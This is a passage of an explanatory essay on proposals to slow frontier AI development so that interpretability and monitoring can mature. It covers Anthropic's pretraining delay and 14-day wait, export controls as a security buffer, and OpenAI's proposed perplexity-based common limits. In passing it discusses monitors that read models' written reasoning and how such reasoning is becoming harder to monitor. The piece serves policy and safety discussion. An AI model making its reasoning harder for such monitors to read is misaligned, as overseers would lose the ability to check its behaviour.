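A safeguard also has to change what the developer does when it finds a problem. Amodei wants a law that requires government agencies or licensed outsiders to test frontier models and lets regulators block their release, or even their training and internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but points out that the major developers already test their models before release, and doubts that such tests will have consequences. He also thinks a company could game a compulsory risk report. He writes that companies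 are not giving embedded evaluators the "employee-like access" they promised because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

### The export-control buffer

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that export controls on chips could create a "security buffer" for interpretability. He thought the controls could give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead, and that those countries could use part of it to work on interpretability. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and thought geopolitical pressure would then make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

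For this to work, the controls have to produce a real lead, and American companies have to agree to use it, because a company that slows down alone also loses ground to its American rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The longest lead he now describes is about as long as the shortest one he hoped for in 2025, and companies could slow down for only part of that time and still stay ahead.

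Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. He especially doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further if American ones held back. If he is right, American companies could slow down for longer than the gap between current models suggests.

The controls reduce chipmakers' sales and may also make it harder to win China's cooperation, which a longer slowdown would probably need. Amodei asks the United States to maintain export controls while it seeks an agreement with China on AI safety. The buffer can exist without interpretability, but it was meant to give interpretability more time, and it does little for safety if developers don't use that time.

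### Six weeks, 14 days and a hundred staff

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Most headlines, including that of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, focused on a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it.

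Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Mathur reports that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the model has been cleared for internal use, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The two-week wait is the one measure that could directly help interpretability catch up. An ordinary delay helps only if safety work continues during it, but this wait lets safety researchers use the best model while capability researchers cannot. Two weeks is short, though, and older models still help with capability research in the meantime.

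The third step is to reassign staff. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These areas do not explicitly include interpretability, though monitoring and alignment could cover it. If a quarter of the 100 worked on interpretability, they would add 10 to 20 per cent to a field of perhaps 125 to 250 people.

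Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. According to the post, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its stock market listing documents, as "more than a month". The post accepts that something was probably moved, since a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk.

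The post also discusses how much Anthropic gave up. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although a stock index was adding the company that day. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, longer than this delay.

### Limits tied to understanding

Pachocki (2026) proposed a different kind of slowdown on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that developers should track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, as a shared measure of progress. He suggests that they commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to monitors that read written reasoning.

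To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text it has not trained on and record the probability p it assigned to each actual next token. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −ln p, so a lower number means better predictions. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the values of −ln p would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average would be 0.80.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the levels at which OpenAI says new abilities appeared. The second column shows each level converted back into a typical probability, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

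| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Unknown |

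Small gains in prediction have therefore come with large gains in ability, and Pachocki doesn't know what further gains in prediction will bring. He warns that AI could help produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with monitoring too, but not fast enough to keep up.

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a limit. Mint's *Explained* reports his warning that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining, such as written reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own graph, although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

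However, perplexity may be a good warning sign for the decline of written reasoning. Pachocki attributes that decline partly to better pretraining, which perplexity measures.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and −ln p adds up to 80 for each. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.64. The second model seems to have passed the range that worries Pachocki, though it is no better at prediction. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this if the companies tested their models on the same text.

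The proposal's largest gap is that it sets no first limit or start date, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the proposal, but no other developer has to follow it. A vague milestone would also let companies declare that they had reached it whenever they wanted to move on.

This proposal depends on interpretability more than the others do. If the successor to reasoning monitors is a tool that reads activations, capability development would have to wait for interpretability, however long that took.

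### Weeks against years

| Measure | Time it could gain |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before new models help with capability research | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days for each such model |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks, once |
| Export controls, as Amodei saw them in 2025 | Part of a lead of one or two years |
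| American lead over China, as Amodei saw it in November 2026 | Part of a lead that is rarely more than six to 12 months |
| Pachocki's common limits | As long as the milestone takes, if developers comply |

When Amodei announced the six-week delay, his estimate for a mature scan, 2030 to 2035, was three to nine years away. Six weeks is about 4 per cent of three years and just over 1 per cent of nine. In the earlier calculation with short forecasts, a six-week delay would raise the chance that interpretability matures before transformative AI by about one percentage point, assuming the whole industry waited and not just Anthropic.

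But short delays can help developers use the tools they already have, because without a delay they may not finish interpretability work on a new model before releasing it. Six weeks is long enough to train an activation verbaliser, run an audit and follow up some of its findings. A year would cover much of the 6 to 18 months in which Anthropic's interpretability team expects its new projects to produce useful results. A delay of months could therefore be enough to produce useful evidence and perhaps some reliable detection. Assurance might take years, which only a limit like Pachocki's or a long international agreement could provide.

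Some safety measures are too slow. Anthropic doubts that isolated computer networks are feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

### The case against slowing down

The technology investor David Sacks objects to the kind of regulator that a compulsory slowdown would need. In an exchange with Amodei reported by Fortune (2026), he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for their queues. He argued that models would wait in long lines for approval and that the United States would handicap itself against China, which would not accept the same rules. Fortune responded in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This answers the objection about queues better than the one about China, because a wait of 60 to 90 days for each model would be significant for a country with a lead of six to 12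 months.

Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and defenders have only a short time to secure important systems first, using the best models. Amodei's essay offers some support: Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and he says AI is finding flaws on this scale across the industry. However, defenders can do much of this work with existing models, which they would still have if training of the next one were delayed. Pachocki also warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

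Another argument is that safety research needs better models to work on. According to Pachocki, progress on alignment has usually been tied to progress in AI in general, and developers could monitor written reasoning only once they had built models that reason in writing. On this view, a long pause might delay the next safety technique. But the same progress is now making written reasoning harder to monitor, so faster development doesn't reliably improve safety.

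Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

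Their disagreement depends largely on how long safety work will take. If it takes a year or two, an American lead might be just long enough, but Lifland thinks it will take many years. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. He also says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't.
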